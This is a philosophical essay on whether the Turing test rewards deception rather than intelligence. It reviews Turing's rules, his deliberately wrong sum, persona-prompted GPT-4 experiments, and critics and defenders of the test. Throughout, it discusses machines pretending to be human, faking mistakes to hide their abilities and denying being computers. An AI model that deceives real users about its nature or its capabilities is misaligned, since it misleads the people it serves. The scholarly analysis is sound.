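# Does the Imitation Game Test Deception Rather Than Intelligence?

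## The imitation game and what it asks of each player

The imitation game is a question-and-answer game for three players that the British mathematician Alan Turing devised to approach the question of whether machines can think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind*, Turing (1950) proposed that a computer play against a human while a questioner, who sees neither of them, tries to work out from typed answers which is which. Later contests and experiments on this pattern are called Turing tests. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about the idea ever since. A common complaint is that the machine does well by getting a person to believe something false about it, so the game may measure a talent for deception and have little to do with intelligence. How fair this complaint is depends a good deal on the rules, which people often misremember.

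Turing proposed the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought hopeless. If the meaning of "machine" and "think" lay in how people commonly use the words, an opinion poll would settle the matter, and he found that absurd. He wanted a question in clearer terms, but he did not claim to be defining thought. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), points out that Turing allowed for machines that think very differently from humans and would lose the game for that reason. Losing therefore proves little, and Turing put forward only winning as evidence of thought.

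### The party game

Turing first described the game with three human players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex. C knows the two only as X and Y, asks them questions, and ends the game by saying which is the man and which is the woman. C receives typed answers, ideally over a teleprinter, a device that sends typed text along a wire, so that tone of voice can't reveal who is who. The two hidden players are called witnesses, a term Turing used and later experimenters have kept.

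A's object is to make C name the players wrongly. In Turing's example, C asks X about the length of X's hair. If A is X, he might answer that it is shingled (a short women's cut) and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. B's object is to help C, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to give truthful answers. She can add that she is the woman and that C should ignore the man, but this doesn't help her, because he can type the same words. Her one real advantage is that she doesn't have to make anything up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* says that the man's best strategy will require some lying.

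### A machine in the man's place

Turing then asked, "What will happen when a machine takes the part of A in this game?" He also asked whether C would decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play. He wrote that these questions replace "Can machines think?"

Turing left it unclear whether the machine has to pass for a woman, as the man had to, or for a human being of either sex. Later in the paper he gives B's part to a man. For this and other reasons, Copeland and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favour the second reading, though the philosopher Susan Sterrett finds two different tests in the text.

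On the second reading, the interrogator knows that one witness is a machine and has to find out which. The human witness tries to help the interrogator, while the machine, like A in the original game, tries to cause a wrong identification. The interrogator may ask about almost anything, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge and a chess problem. The witnesses may boast about their charms or strength, but the interrogator cannot demand a practical demonstration. Turing saw the typed link as a way to draw a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, because he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions.

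Turing also considered whether the machine might do better with a strategy other than imitating a person. He thought this unlikely to matter much and, without going into the theory of the game, assumed that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give. So the rules set only the aim, and the imitation that gives the game its name is an assumption about how to win.

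### The criterion and the prediction

Turing's stated criterion compares how often interrogators make the wrong identification in two sets of games, one between a man and a woman and one in which a machine plays. Suppose interrogators are wrong in 40% of the man-woman games. A machine then meets the criterion if they are also wrong in about 40% of its games. If men were poor at posing as women and misled the interrogator only 20% of the time, the target would drop to 20%. The man-woman game therefore sets the machine's target as well as introducing the idea, and Copeland describes it as part of the protocol for scoring the test.

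Later in the paper, Turing said he believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He supposed that these computers would store about a billion binary digits, roughly six thousand times as many as the Manchester machine he described. He also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

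This is a forecast about the year 2000, but many readers have treated it as a rule. They reason that if the interrogator is right at most 70% of the time, the machine wins at least 30% of the time, so 30% must be the pass mark. According to *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022), the organisers of a much-publicised contest in 2014 counted a program as passing if at least 30% of the judges took it for a human, and they announced that a chatbot had done so. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) also refers to "Turing's criterion" of misidentification 30% of the time, but then questions the figure. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) notes that later interpretations often cite a benchmark around this figure, although Turing set no strict numerical threshold.

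The case against the 30% mark is strong. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time does much better than chance, which is 50%, so people can usually spot a machine at this level. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, call the benchmark arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant it as a definition of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the percentage and the time limit as adjustable settings of the test, for which Turing chose particular values in one prediction. On that view, the test could still be a good one even if the prediction were badly wrong.

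Turing made another forecast in a BBC radio discussion in January 1952. Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. He may have grown more cautious in the two years after his first forecast. But the two forecasts fit together easily if he regarded 30% after five minutes as a respectable result some way short of success, and they are hard to reconcile if he regarded it as a pass.

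A percentage means little without the number of games behind it. Turing imagined using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right. If a program misleads three judges out of ten on one afternoon, that is very weak evidence of how an average interrogator would do. The length of the questioning and the interrogator's skill also matter.

### Three players or two

In the imitation game, the interrogator questions two witnesses and has to choose between them. Many later contests and experiments drop one witness, so the interrogator talks to a single partner and says whether it is a person or a machine.

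Turing gave this two-party form some support. In the 1950 paper he compared the game "with the player B omitted" to a viva voce, an oral examination that tests whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it parrot fashion. In the 1952 radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he replaced the lone interrogator with a jury that judges repeatedly and is sometimes dealing with a man rather than a machine. Jones and Bergen say the form is popular because it is easier to run and because the result doesn't depend on how humanlike the second witness seems.

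A verdict means something different with one witness than with two. With two witnesses, the interrogator must call exactly one of them human, so a trusting interrogator doesn't favor the machine, because the human witness benefits equally from that trust. The natural measure is the win rate, the share of three-party games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Guessing would produce a win rate of 50%. With one witness, a trusting interrogator can call everybody human, which gives the machine a perfect score, and a suspicious one can call everybody a machine. Interpreting a two-party result therefore requires other figures.

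Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people, some to act as human witnesses and the rest to hold one five-minute conversation each and give a verdict. The interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human in 54% of its games, compared with 22% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and 67% for the human witnesses. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were not simply judging every witness to be human. GPT-4's 54% did not differ significantly from 50%, so Jones and Bergen counted it as a pass of this version of the test. But the interrogators judged real people to be human significantly more often than GPT-4, so it would have failed a stricter test that required a machine to seem human as often as a person does. Neither standard is Turing's own comparison, since nobody in the experiment played the man-woman game.

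The human witness's job also becomes less demanding. In Turing's game, B has a rival in the same conversation and can try to expose him, or at least give answers he would struggle to match. The two-party form has no such rival. Jones and Bergen told their human witnesses to persuade the interrogator that they were human, which they could attempt without saying anything false. The machine's job is the same in both forms.

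### The machines that now play

GPT-4 and most of the other machines in recent Turing tests are large language models, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train a model by running it over enormous amounts of text. At each point, the program estimates which word, or often which piece of a word, is likely to come next. The training procedure then adjusts the values slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After many such corrections, the model has learned what PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* calls "the statistical patterns of human language". To answer a question, the program continues the text of the conversation. It selects a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

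People wrote most of the text on which these models first trained, so a likely continuation of a conversation tends to resemble what a person would have written next. Turing assumed his machine would use a similar strategy. The resemblance comes from the training method, so no programmer had to work out what a person would say about sonnets.

Developers usually go on to train the model to converse, and preference training is a common way to do this. People compare alternative answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Because human judges are slow and expensive, developers often train a second model to predict these judgements and take over the marking. The procedure then adjusts the first model's numerical values so that answers like the well-marked ones become more probable. If the judges like courtesy and thoroughness, the model becomes courteous and thorough, which is roughly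 the manner most users of commercial chatbots know.

That manner is a handicap in a Turing test, because few strangers chat in tidy, well-informed paragraphs. Experimenters get around it with a persona prompt, a set of written instructions placed before the conversation that gives the model a human character and a style of writing. The model then continues a text that opens with a description of somebody, and its values do not change. Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4 to behave as a young person who wrote very briefly, didn't take the game very seriously, used slang and made occasional spelling mistakes. They added a name, a home city and some recent news. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reports substantial differences in performance between prompts given to the same model. A score therefore reflects both the model and the prompt, which the researchers wrote in these experiments.

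The slang and the spelling mistakes serve the aim Turing gave A, which is to make the interrogator reach the wrong verdict. B can play her part by answering every question truthfully. A machine that did the same would lose as soon as somebody asked whether it was a machine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, because the human witness is there to help and will answer honestly. Turing expected the machine to use tricks, and his rules require it to. It is therefore unclear whether a mistaken verdict shows that the machine is intelligent or that it can make someone believe a falsehood.

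## The objection, premise by premise

Critics often make the complaint about deception in a sentence or two. It is easier to judge as an argument in steps:

1. To pass, a machine must make the interrogator believe, falsely, that it is human.
2. Doing this is deception.
3. Skill at this kind of deception and intelligence can come apart. An unintelligent machine may have the skill, and an intelligent machine may lack it.
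4. So a pass shows that a machine has misrepresented itself successfully, and not that it has any intellectual competence.

Premise 1 follows almost directly from the rules, though it overstates them slightly. If interrogators are only guessing, a machine can reach a 50% win rate without convincing anyone that it is human. It still has to keep the interrogator from finding out that it is a machine, which is enough for the critics' argument. Avoiding premise 1 entirely requires changing the rules, as people who propose tests without deception do.

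Anyone who compares the machine to an actor is disputing premise 2. The interrogator has agreed to play and knows that one witness is trying to mislead, so perhaps the machine deceives nobody in the ordinary sense. This reply matters a good deal to the complaint that the test encourages dishonesty, but much less to the conclusion about intelligence. The argument still works if we replace "deception" with "impersonation" throughout, because it may also be possible to be good at playing a part without being intelligent, or the reverse.

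Premise 3 contains two claims, and some defenders of the test answer them differently. They deny that an unintelligent machine could have the skill, because they think it couldn't keep up the imitation under competent questioning. They usually grant that an intelligent machine may lack it, but call this irrelevant because Turing never claimed that every thinking machine would pass.

One can also accept all three premises and reject the conclusion. Coughs and chest infections can each occur without the other, but doctors still ask about coughs as evidence of infection. The conclusion also treats misrepresentation and competence as alternatives, but keeping up a false identity through an hour of hostile questions might take a lot of competence.

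### Who has made the objection

The idea behind premise 3 is older than the complaint about deception. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, in *Turing Test: 50 Years Later*, trace one version to the philosopher Keith Gunderson, who in 1964 described a toe-stepping game. An interrogator puts a foot through an opening in a wall and has to tell, from the way somebody steps on it, whether that person is a man or a woman. Gunderson then imagined replacing the man with a box that drops a rock whenever an electric eye detects a foot. Even if the interrogator were wrong as often as before, he argued, we would conclude that somebody had rigged a box to stand in for a person in this game, not that the box could imitate. He thought a machine might likewise succeed at the imitation game by means other than intelligence.

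John Stevenson replied in 1976 that a machine which is good at the imitation game must be able to do an impressive range of other things. This is a good reply, since conversation has no obvious limit, unlike toe-stepping, which has one move. But it depends on interrogators asking varied questions.

The claim that an intelligent machine may fail the game also has an early source in P. H. Millar, who argued in 1973 that the game forces us to ascribe human aims and a human cultural background to the machine. He thought a machine, or a Martian, should be free to show its intelligence through behaviour suited to its own aims.

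In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the computer scientists Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern first complain that the test requires deception. A machine has to fool the interrogator as well as show what it can do. If she asks about its height or its parents, it must either dodge the question or assume a false identity. They concede that this is only a game and "not really lying", and they accept Turing's view that intelligent behaviour is what to look for. All else being equal, they would prefer a test in which a machine can show that it is thinking without pretending to be human. Someone could share this preference and still think that passing Turing's test is impressive.

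Levesque and colleagues' second complaint is more serious. People are very forgiving about what they accept as conversation, so a program can evade questions with jokes and changes of subject, and a few minutes of questioning may not get past them. If that is right, the format itself helps unintelligent machines to pass. They propose replacing conversation with multiple-choice questions about ambiguous sentences.

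The computer scientist Toby Walsh goes further in *The Meta-Turing Test*. He writes that the test "rewards deceptive behavior" and that the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs, arguably identifies "deceptive prowess" rather than intelligence. Walsh thus reaches the argument's conclusion about one contest, but he doesn't extend it to every possible Turing test. His own proposal keeps the imitation but has the machines act as judges too.

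An article in Scientific American puts the objection more bluntly, claiming that a machine asked whether it has feelings "must lie to win". This is too strong. A machine can avoid the question, which the same article describes as the usual trick, and a machine with feelings could truthfully say yes. The question "Are you a computer?" supports the objection better, because even refusing to answer looks suspicious.

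Other critics care mainly about what researchers should try to build. Noever and Ciolino (2022), in *The Turing Deception*, call deceiving "unwitting humans" one of the most troubling goals in AI, although interrogators in Turing's game know that a machine is present. They also quote a remark from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook that aeronautical engineers don't aim to build machines that pigeons would mistake for other pigeons. The comparison is a good argument against imitation as an engineering goal but a weaker one against imitation as evidence of intelligence, since a machine that fooled pigeons would be able to fly.

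### Pantsar's version

The philosopher Markus Pantsar gives the fullest statement of the objection in *Intelligence is not deception* (2025). He begins by noting that nearly every AI textbook discusses the test, yet researchers were mostly indifferent when somebody announced that a program had passed it. He blames this indifference on the test's focus on deception, and asks why anyone would connect intelligence with deception. He guesses that Turing didn't see deception as a main feature of intelligence and included it because it suited the experimental set-up.

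Pantsar uses "deception" to mean that the program presents itself as something it is not, a human being. This is wide enough to cover actors as well as swindlers, because it doesn't require an intention to mislead, or even that anybody ends up with a false belief. Premise 2 is then true almost by definition, and the reply that the machine is only playing a part no longer counts against it. But calling the machine deceptive in this sense doesn't criticize it, as the word usually would, so the argument depends on premise 3.

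For premise 3, Pantsar uses animals as an example. Many birds draw predators away by acting injured, and biologists usually regard this as instinct rather than intelligence, though some have argued that birds learn part of it. An animal may also be intelligent in other ways but unable to deceive. He thinks this second problem could be worse for machines, because people usually want to know when they are dealing with a computer. Developers therefore have a reason not to build the ability the test requires.

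Pantsar's bird example shows that some deception takes no intelligence, but the bird gives a single performance to a predator that can't ask it anything. An interrogator can ask about sonnets, chess and the witness's childhood, and can come back to an earlier answer that sounded odd. The example doesn't show that an unintelligent system could get through such questioning, which is what Pantsar needs. He also offers ChatGPT as a system that can appear intelligent by impersonating human answers, and says that few experts would ascribe any intelligence to it. But this was already in dispute when he wrote, and he himself cites an essay in which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claim that artificial general intelligence has arrived, so ChatGPT is weak evidence that unintelligent machines can pass the test.

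Pantsar's argument about developers is stronger, and he refines it by separating two practices. Organisers may conceal a machine's identity, for instance by giving it a human-looking name and email address, so that prejudice doesn't affect the verdict. Designers may also shape what the machine says so that people will take it for a human. Pantsar objects mainly to the second. His proposal, in which a machine joins an online community without the members' knowledge, keeps the concealment but tries to avoid shaping what the machine says to make it seem human.

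### The honest witness and the pretender

Pantsar also objects that the usual version of the test is unfair. The human witness is "just being themself", while the machine has the harder job of impersonating somebody.

Turing's first description of the game doesn't have this problem in the same form, since the man and the machine that replaces him both pretend to be a woman. In *The Turing Test: The First 50 Years*, French (2000) says both play "out of character" and must rely on a theory of what women are like. He thinks the modern version, in which a machine competes against a person of either sex, is almost certainly harder for the machine.

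Saygin and colleagues call the game "inherently about deception" but regard its design as fair. On their reading, the man and the machine are both impostors, and the woman is a fixed point of reference for both, so her being able to tell the truth doesn't make the game unfair. It becomes unfair when experimenters drop the man-woman games and require a machine to seem human as often as a real person does.

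Even then, unfairness to the machine may not count against a pass. A runner who wins a race while carrying a heavy pack has shown more than one who wins without it. Such unfairness is a reason to draw no conclusion from a failure. It weakens a pass only if it handicaps intelligent machines more than unintelligent ones, which a requirement to pretend might do. An intelligent machine may have scruples about pretending, or its developers may have trained it not to pretend, whereas a chatbot written purely to win a contest will have neither the scruples nor the training.

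### How much a pass should count for

To say that deception and intelligence can come apart is to say very little, because the same is true of almost any skill and any test for it. The question is how often they do. Write P(pass | intelligent) for the probability that a machine passes if it is intelligent, and P(pass | not intelligent) for the probability that it passes if it is not. A pass is evidence of intelligence only if the first probability is higher than the second, and the ratio between them measures how strong the evidence is. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

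odds of intelligence after a pass = odds before × P(pass | intelligent) ÷ P(pass | not intelligent)

Suppose that a contest attracts two kinds of entrant. One is an evasive chatbot with no intelligence. It passes 40% of the time (an invented figure) by changing the subject, behaving whimsically and pretending not to be a native speaker, all tricks that *The Meta-Turing Test* describes. The other is an able machine that always fails because it answers "Are you a computer?" truthfully. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, French (2012) imagines a machine much like the second, which says "I'm not trying to fool you" and offers to discuss romantic poetry or the financial crisis instead.

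If these are the only entrants, P(pass | intelligent) is zero. Every machine that passes is then an evasive chatbot, so a pass proves that the machine is not intelligent.

That result is extreme because it leaves out able machines that are willing to pretend to be human. Suppose some are willing, and these pass 80% of the time. P(pass | intelligent) then depends on what share of the able machines refuse to pretend. If a quarter refuse, P(pass | intelligent) is 60%. The table assumes that, before the contest, an entrant has a 50% probability of being intelligent.

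| Able machines that refuse to pretend | Intelligent machines that pass | Unintelligent machines that pass | Probability of intelligence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 75% | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| 75%, with harder questioning | 20% | 4% | 83% |

When half of the able machines refuse to pretend, a pass is no evidence either way about intelligence, and when three quarters refuse, it is evidence against intelligence. In the last row, longer and more skilful questioning has cut the chatbot's pass rate to 4%, while intelligent machines that are willing to pretend pass as often as before. Most intelligent machines still fail, but a pass is now strong evidence of intelligence because unintelligent machines hardly ever pass.

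The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours reading Turing's test in this probabilistic way. On this reading, success should raise our confidence that a machine is intelligent. Turing didn't specify by how much, and the amount depends on how demanding the games were. The philosopher James Moor reached a similar view in 1976. According to Saygin and colleagues, he thought the evidence was good because an interrogator can test, directly or indirectly, virtually every activity that we would count as a sign of thinking, and because competence in one activity isn't enough to pass. Both are reasons to think that P(pass | not intelligent) is low. Moor's case therefore depends on severe questioning, and it lends little support to contests with short conversations and lenient judges.

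### The reply that failures don't count

Defenders of Turing reply to the case of the truthful machine that he proposed passing as a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one. On his proposal, whatever passes is intelligent, but something intelligent may still fail. An intelligent machine that fails is therefore a counterexample only to the claim that passing is necessary. As French puts it in *The Turing Test: The First 50 Years*, "failing it proves nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same reasoning to machines that refuse to lie on moral grounds, though it notes that Floridi and Chiriatti (2020) take the opposite view, that passing is necessary but not sufficient. On their view, the truthful machine would be a serious problem for the test.

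The reply seems right as a reading of Turing, but it leaves the test vulnerable to false positives. If even one machine passes without being intelligent, passing is not sufficient for intelligence. In the terms used above, strict sufficiency requires P(pass | not intelligent) to be zero. If it is, a single pass proves that a machine is intelligent, however many truthful machines have failed.

Pantsar appears to reverse necessary and sufficient conditions. He attributes to Shieber and Gonçalves a reading of Turing on which the test supplies a sufficient condition for intelligence. On this reading, he writes, it doesn't matter if the test credits unintelligent machines with intelligence, as long as it captures all the intelligent ones. But a test that captures all the intelligent machines supplies a necessary condition, while a sufficient condition must exclude every unintelligent machine.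 Pantsar is sceptical of this reading and thinks Turing wanted to exclude false positives too, so the slip does little harm to his own argument.

The mix-up may arise because two different errors are both called false negatives. Pantsar sees Turing's paper partly as an answer to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who held that electronic machines could not have intelligence. Someone with Jefferson's view makes the first error, refusing to credit an intelligent machine whatever it does. A test that hides the machine's identity can correct this prejudice, but only for machines that pass. The second error occurs when an intelligent machine fails the test, and hiding its identity does not correct that. A pass would also have to be trustworthy to persuade a sceptic like Jefferson, which again requires few false positives.

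The claim that passing is strictly sufficient for intelligence faces an objection even without an actual program that passes. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a creature, usually called Blockhead, that has a stored response for every possible input at every stage of its life. If Blockhead is possible and has no intelligence, then passing doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. A defender can reply that nobody could build Blockhead, and claim only that a pass is strong evidence of intelligence. That is reasonable, but it makes false negatives matter again. Every intelligent machine that fails lowers P(pass | intelligent) and so weakens a pass as evidence, as the first three rows of the table show. French's remark that failing proves nothing also needs qualifying, because if a pass is evidence for intelligence, a failure must be at least slight evidence against it. In the last row of the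 table, failing lowers the probability that a machine is intelligent from 50% to about 45%.

The people who make intelligent machines partly decide how many such machines would refuse to pretend. Noever and Ciolino report that in 2022 ChatGPT said it was a machine when they asked it directly, and that many researchers thought any such model should. But a model that admits to being a machine in one setting may still pretend to be human in another if it is given a persona prompt like the one Jones and Bergen used.

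## What Turing said about pretence, mistakes and coaching

Turing's remarks between 1948 and 1952 about machines passing for human are not easy to reconcile. In some he plainly expects the machine to mislead people, but in others he seems to dislike trickery and wants the machine to acquire its human qualities by learning. Any account of whether he based his test on deception has to address both kinds of remark.

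### The wrong sum

Soon after introducing the game, Turing gives a few sample questions and answers. The witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge because it "never could write poetry". The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about 30 seconds the witness answers 105,621. The interrogator next poses a simple chess problem, and the witness finds the checkmate in 15 seconds.

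The correct sum is 105,721. Turing doesn't mention the mistake, which is a very human one. The tens column comes to 12, and somebody who forgets to carry the 1 will get 16 instead of 17 in the hundreds column and arrive at 105,621. This could be a slip by Turing or the printer, but a later passage in the paper makes that unlikely.

Turing replies to the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. He imagines a critic who thinks the interrogator could expose the machine by setting it sums, because its answers would be too accurate. Turing responds that a machine programmed for the game would not try to give the right answers, but would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". He adds that a mechanical fault would probably show up as a poor decision about what sort of mistake to make. A good player therefore has to make plausible errors, such as forgetting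 to carry a digit, and avoid absurd ones, such as answering 12 to a sum of large numbers.

This seems clearly meant to mislead, since the machine could give the correct answer but gives a wrong one so that the interrogator will draw a false conclusion. Copeland reads the rules the same way in his introduction to Turing's paper. He says that the computer may do everything possible to force a wrong identification, and might answer "No" to "Are you a computer?"

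Other readers take a gentler view of the machine's mistakes. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) describes allowing a thinking machine to make mistakes as one of Turing's design concepts. Bernardo Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, similarly says the incorrect sum in Turing's paper illustrates that machines should be allowed to make mistakes, especially as they learn. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that Turing was interested in the intelligence of average people, who make mistakes, so a machine must make them too. Ordinary writers of English, for example, never quite achieve perfect spelling. Kabbach adds that the machine's mistakes must be ones ordinary people make, and that identifying these is a scientific problem in its own right.

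Kabbach makes a good case that mistakes are part of what the machine should imitate, but making a mistake is different from faking one. A schoolchild who forgets to carry has got the sum wrong, whereas a machine that works out 105,721 and then types 105,621 is doing exactly what its programmer intended.

Turing's terms don't quite capture this difference. He separates "errors of functioning", where a fault makes the machine depart from its design, from "errors of conclusion", where the machine types something false. His more serious example of an error of conclusion is a machine that generalises from past cases and sometimes reaches a wrong result. A deliberately wrong sum is also an error of conclusion by his definition, even though the machine did not reach a wrong result. So one can agree with Turing that machines make mistakes and still question whether a deliberately wrong sum is one.

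Turing assumed that the machine would do best by giving the answers a man would naturally give. In practice, this differs little from setting out to confuse the interrogator, though it sounds more innocent. A man naturally takes a while over a five-figure sum and sometimes gets it wrong, so the machine would do the same. If asked whether he is a computer, he naturally and honestly says "no", but a machine that gives the same answer is not telling the truth.

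### Tricks on the radio

Turing was more explicit in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a BBC discussion in January 1952 with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Jefferson. He said the machine must "try and pretend to be a man" and would fail if its performance was unconvincing. According to Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum, he would permit the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". His examples, which Kabbach quotes, were waiting a bit before answering and making spelling mistakes.

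Both examples are mild, because a delay or a misspelling hides the machine's greater speed and accuracy. Proudfoot thinks the permission also lets the machine evade awkward questions by posing as a foreigner who knows little of the local culture and vocabulary. Turing's phrase does cover that pose, though it seems more serious in a test of intelligence because it hides something the machine can't do.

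Some later programmers used the same tricks. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) describes Julia, a chatbot of the 1990s that paused and left typing errors in its replies. Philip Maymin, who entered a program for the Loebner Prize in 1995, made it type so slowly that one judge had time for only one or two questions. Turing expressly allowed the machine to wait before answering. But he also said that the interrogator could ask anything, which is of little use if the machine spends most of the session typing.

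In the same broadcast Turing suggested that the machine might not have to fake everything. He said that "computing machines aren't really infallible at all", so perfect accuracy would not necessarily expose one. He also thought that humanlike emotions might arise in a machine as "a sort of by-product of genuine teaching". As Proudfoot points out, a machine with such emotions would not need to pretend to have them.

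### Fallibility without coaching

The hope that teaching would produce human qualities comes from the last part of the 1950 paper. Turing estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write a program that could play the game, if none of their work was discarded. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested building a much simpler machine, corresponding to a child's mind, and educating it.

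According to the printed text, one result of preparing the machine for the game in this way is that "'human fallibility' is likely to be omitted in a rather natural way". By "natural", Turing means without special "coaching". "Omitted" seems to mean that an educated machine would lack human fallibility. But Turing gives a reason to expect fallibility when he goes on to say that learnt processes never produce completely certain results, since otherwise they could not be unlearnt. Copeland notes that "omitted" is presumably a misprint. "Imitated" would make sense, but this is a guess, and Turing's typescript is lost.

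Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, keeps the word "omitted" and adds an explanation in brackets, so that fallibility is omitted "[from the teaching]" and "[learned]" without special coaching. On this reading, the teacher leaves fallibility out of the lessons and the machine picks it up anyway. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the bracketed words are Gonçalves's. Whether or not "omitted" is a misprint, Turing expected an educated machine to make human mistakes without special training.

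Turing also notices the tension between this remark and an earlier page, apparently the one about deliberate mistakes. In a parenthesis he tells the reader to reconcile the two, but he does not do so himself.

The simplest way to reconcile the two passages is to assume that Turing had different machines in mind. The machine that deliberately gets sums wrong was programmed for the game, and its arithmetic is otherwise perfect. A machine that learned arithmetic as a child does would be less reliable to begin with, so it would have less accuracy to hide.

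But this removes the need for only one kind of trick. A fallible, well-educated machine still has to respond when the interrogator asks whether it is a computer or where it grew up. Gonçalves accepts this in *Passed the Turing Test*, writing that Turing's child machines would "naturally learn the ability to deceive an observer". Turing's interest in learning therefore doesn't show that he wanted the machine to be honest.

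### The charge of cheating

Turing returned to education in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society. He argued against the claim that you cannot make a machine think for you. He contended that machines could simulate the human mind very closely, and asked what would prove it.

In an argument Gonçalves quotes at length, Turing grants that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well in any range of tests, but he doesn't think this would prove his point. People would detect the machine because it would keep making the same kind of mistake, and nobody could correct it by argument. He thinks it would be much more impressive to start with a comparatively simple machine and let it learn from experience. An experimenter could speed up the learning by selecting the machine's experiences, and this selection might be called education.

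Turing then warns that it would be easy to arrange the machine's experiences so that its structure automatically built itself up into a form somebody had intended beforehand. He calls this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as "having a man inside the machine". Gonçalves's 2025 defence credits the warning to a different 1951 broadcast, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, but it comes from the '51 Society talk, which Gonçalves (2024) cites for the same words in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*.

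Turing's warning criticises an experimenter who says that a machine has learned something when the experimenter has in effect put it there, not a machine that deceives the interrogator. The audience then credits the machine with a person's intelligence, just as it would if a man were hiding inside. Suppose a machine learned arithmetic by itself and then gave false answers to hide its skill. It would be deceiving the interrogator, but nobody would be cheating in Turing's sense. The charge of cheating would be much more reasonable if a programmer had written a rule for when the machine should omit a carry.

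The warning counts against scripted tricks, though not because they mislead the interrogator. It also counts against persona prompts, which look like a modern form of coaching.

It is less clear how far Turing would have taken this objection. Every teacher intends some result, and Turing's 1950 paper describes learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, so he can hardly have thought that all teaching with a goal was cheating. He seems to have objected to fixing the outcome so completely in advance that the learning is only for show.

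### Gonçalves's defence

In his 2025 article, Gonçalves uses the remarks on coaching and cheating to argue that Turing did not encourage fooling people. He says deception in the game was merely "a playful means to an end". The end was to show that a machine could learn enough to do what people regarded as a mark of thinking. He blames the later emphasis on fooling people on Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who created ELIZA.

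Much of the defence depends on reading the game as a thought experiment. Turing keeps changing the players, and at one point he imagines a digital computer playing against another machine. Gonçalves compares this with the physicist Ernst Mach's view that varying the conditions is the basic method of thought experiments.

The game between two machines matters most for the question of deception. Turing had shown that one digital computer, with enough storage and speed, can mimic any machine that moves in definite steps. He wrote that if the computer played against the machine it was mimicking, the interrogator would be unable to distinguish them. Imitation in this sense means reproducing another system's behaviour, which has no obvious connection with trickery. Gonçalves traces this idea of imitation to Turing's mathematical work of 1936.

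Gonçalves also thinks that Turing chose conversation to meet his critics' standard. Turing had been content with chess until 1949, when Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi insisted that machines would have to master language. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a small experiment from his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, in which a chess player may find it difficult to tell a human opponent from a chess program. The program only has to play chess and doesn't have to say anything about itself, so the need for false answers arose when Turing moved to conversation.

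On this account, Turing asked whether machines could learn to do something that people thought required intelligence, whereas Weizenbaum asked how easily a simple program with a prepared script could lead people to see intelligence in it. Weizenbaum published an article called *How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent* in 1962, and in 1966 he described his experiment with ELIZA as a "striking form of Turing's test". Gonçalves points out that Weizenbaum had his main result within four years, while Turing expected his own project to take fifty.

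The claim about Weizenbaum is at best half right. He may well have inspired the chatbots that later entered contests, but the emphasis on fooling people is older. Turing wrote about confusing the interrogator in 1950 and talked about tricks in 1952. Copeland quotes a summary of the test that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy published in 1956, six years before Weizenbaum's article, in which the machine must answer "sufficiently well to deceive a human questioner for a reasonable period of time". Gonçalves's defence doesn't discuss the deliberate mistakes of 1950 or the tricks of 1952, which are the passages hardest to reconcile with it.

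Gonçalves also says that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. He concludes from this, in his 2024 article on the thought experiment, that nobody has ever seen a practical Turing test. Pantsar agrees that Turing opposed training machines specifically to pass.

The 1950 paper gives this rule little support. When Turing discusses which machines may play, he first wants to permit every kind of engineering technique, then restricts the game to digital computers. He says nothing there about how anyone may prepare them. Later he writes that the problem is to find out "how to programme these machines to play the game". He also says that special coaching in fallibility will be unnecessary, but not that it disqualifies the machine.

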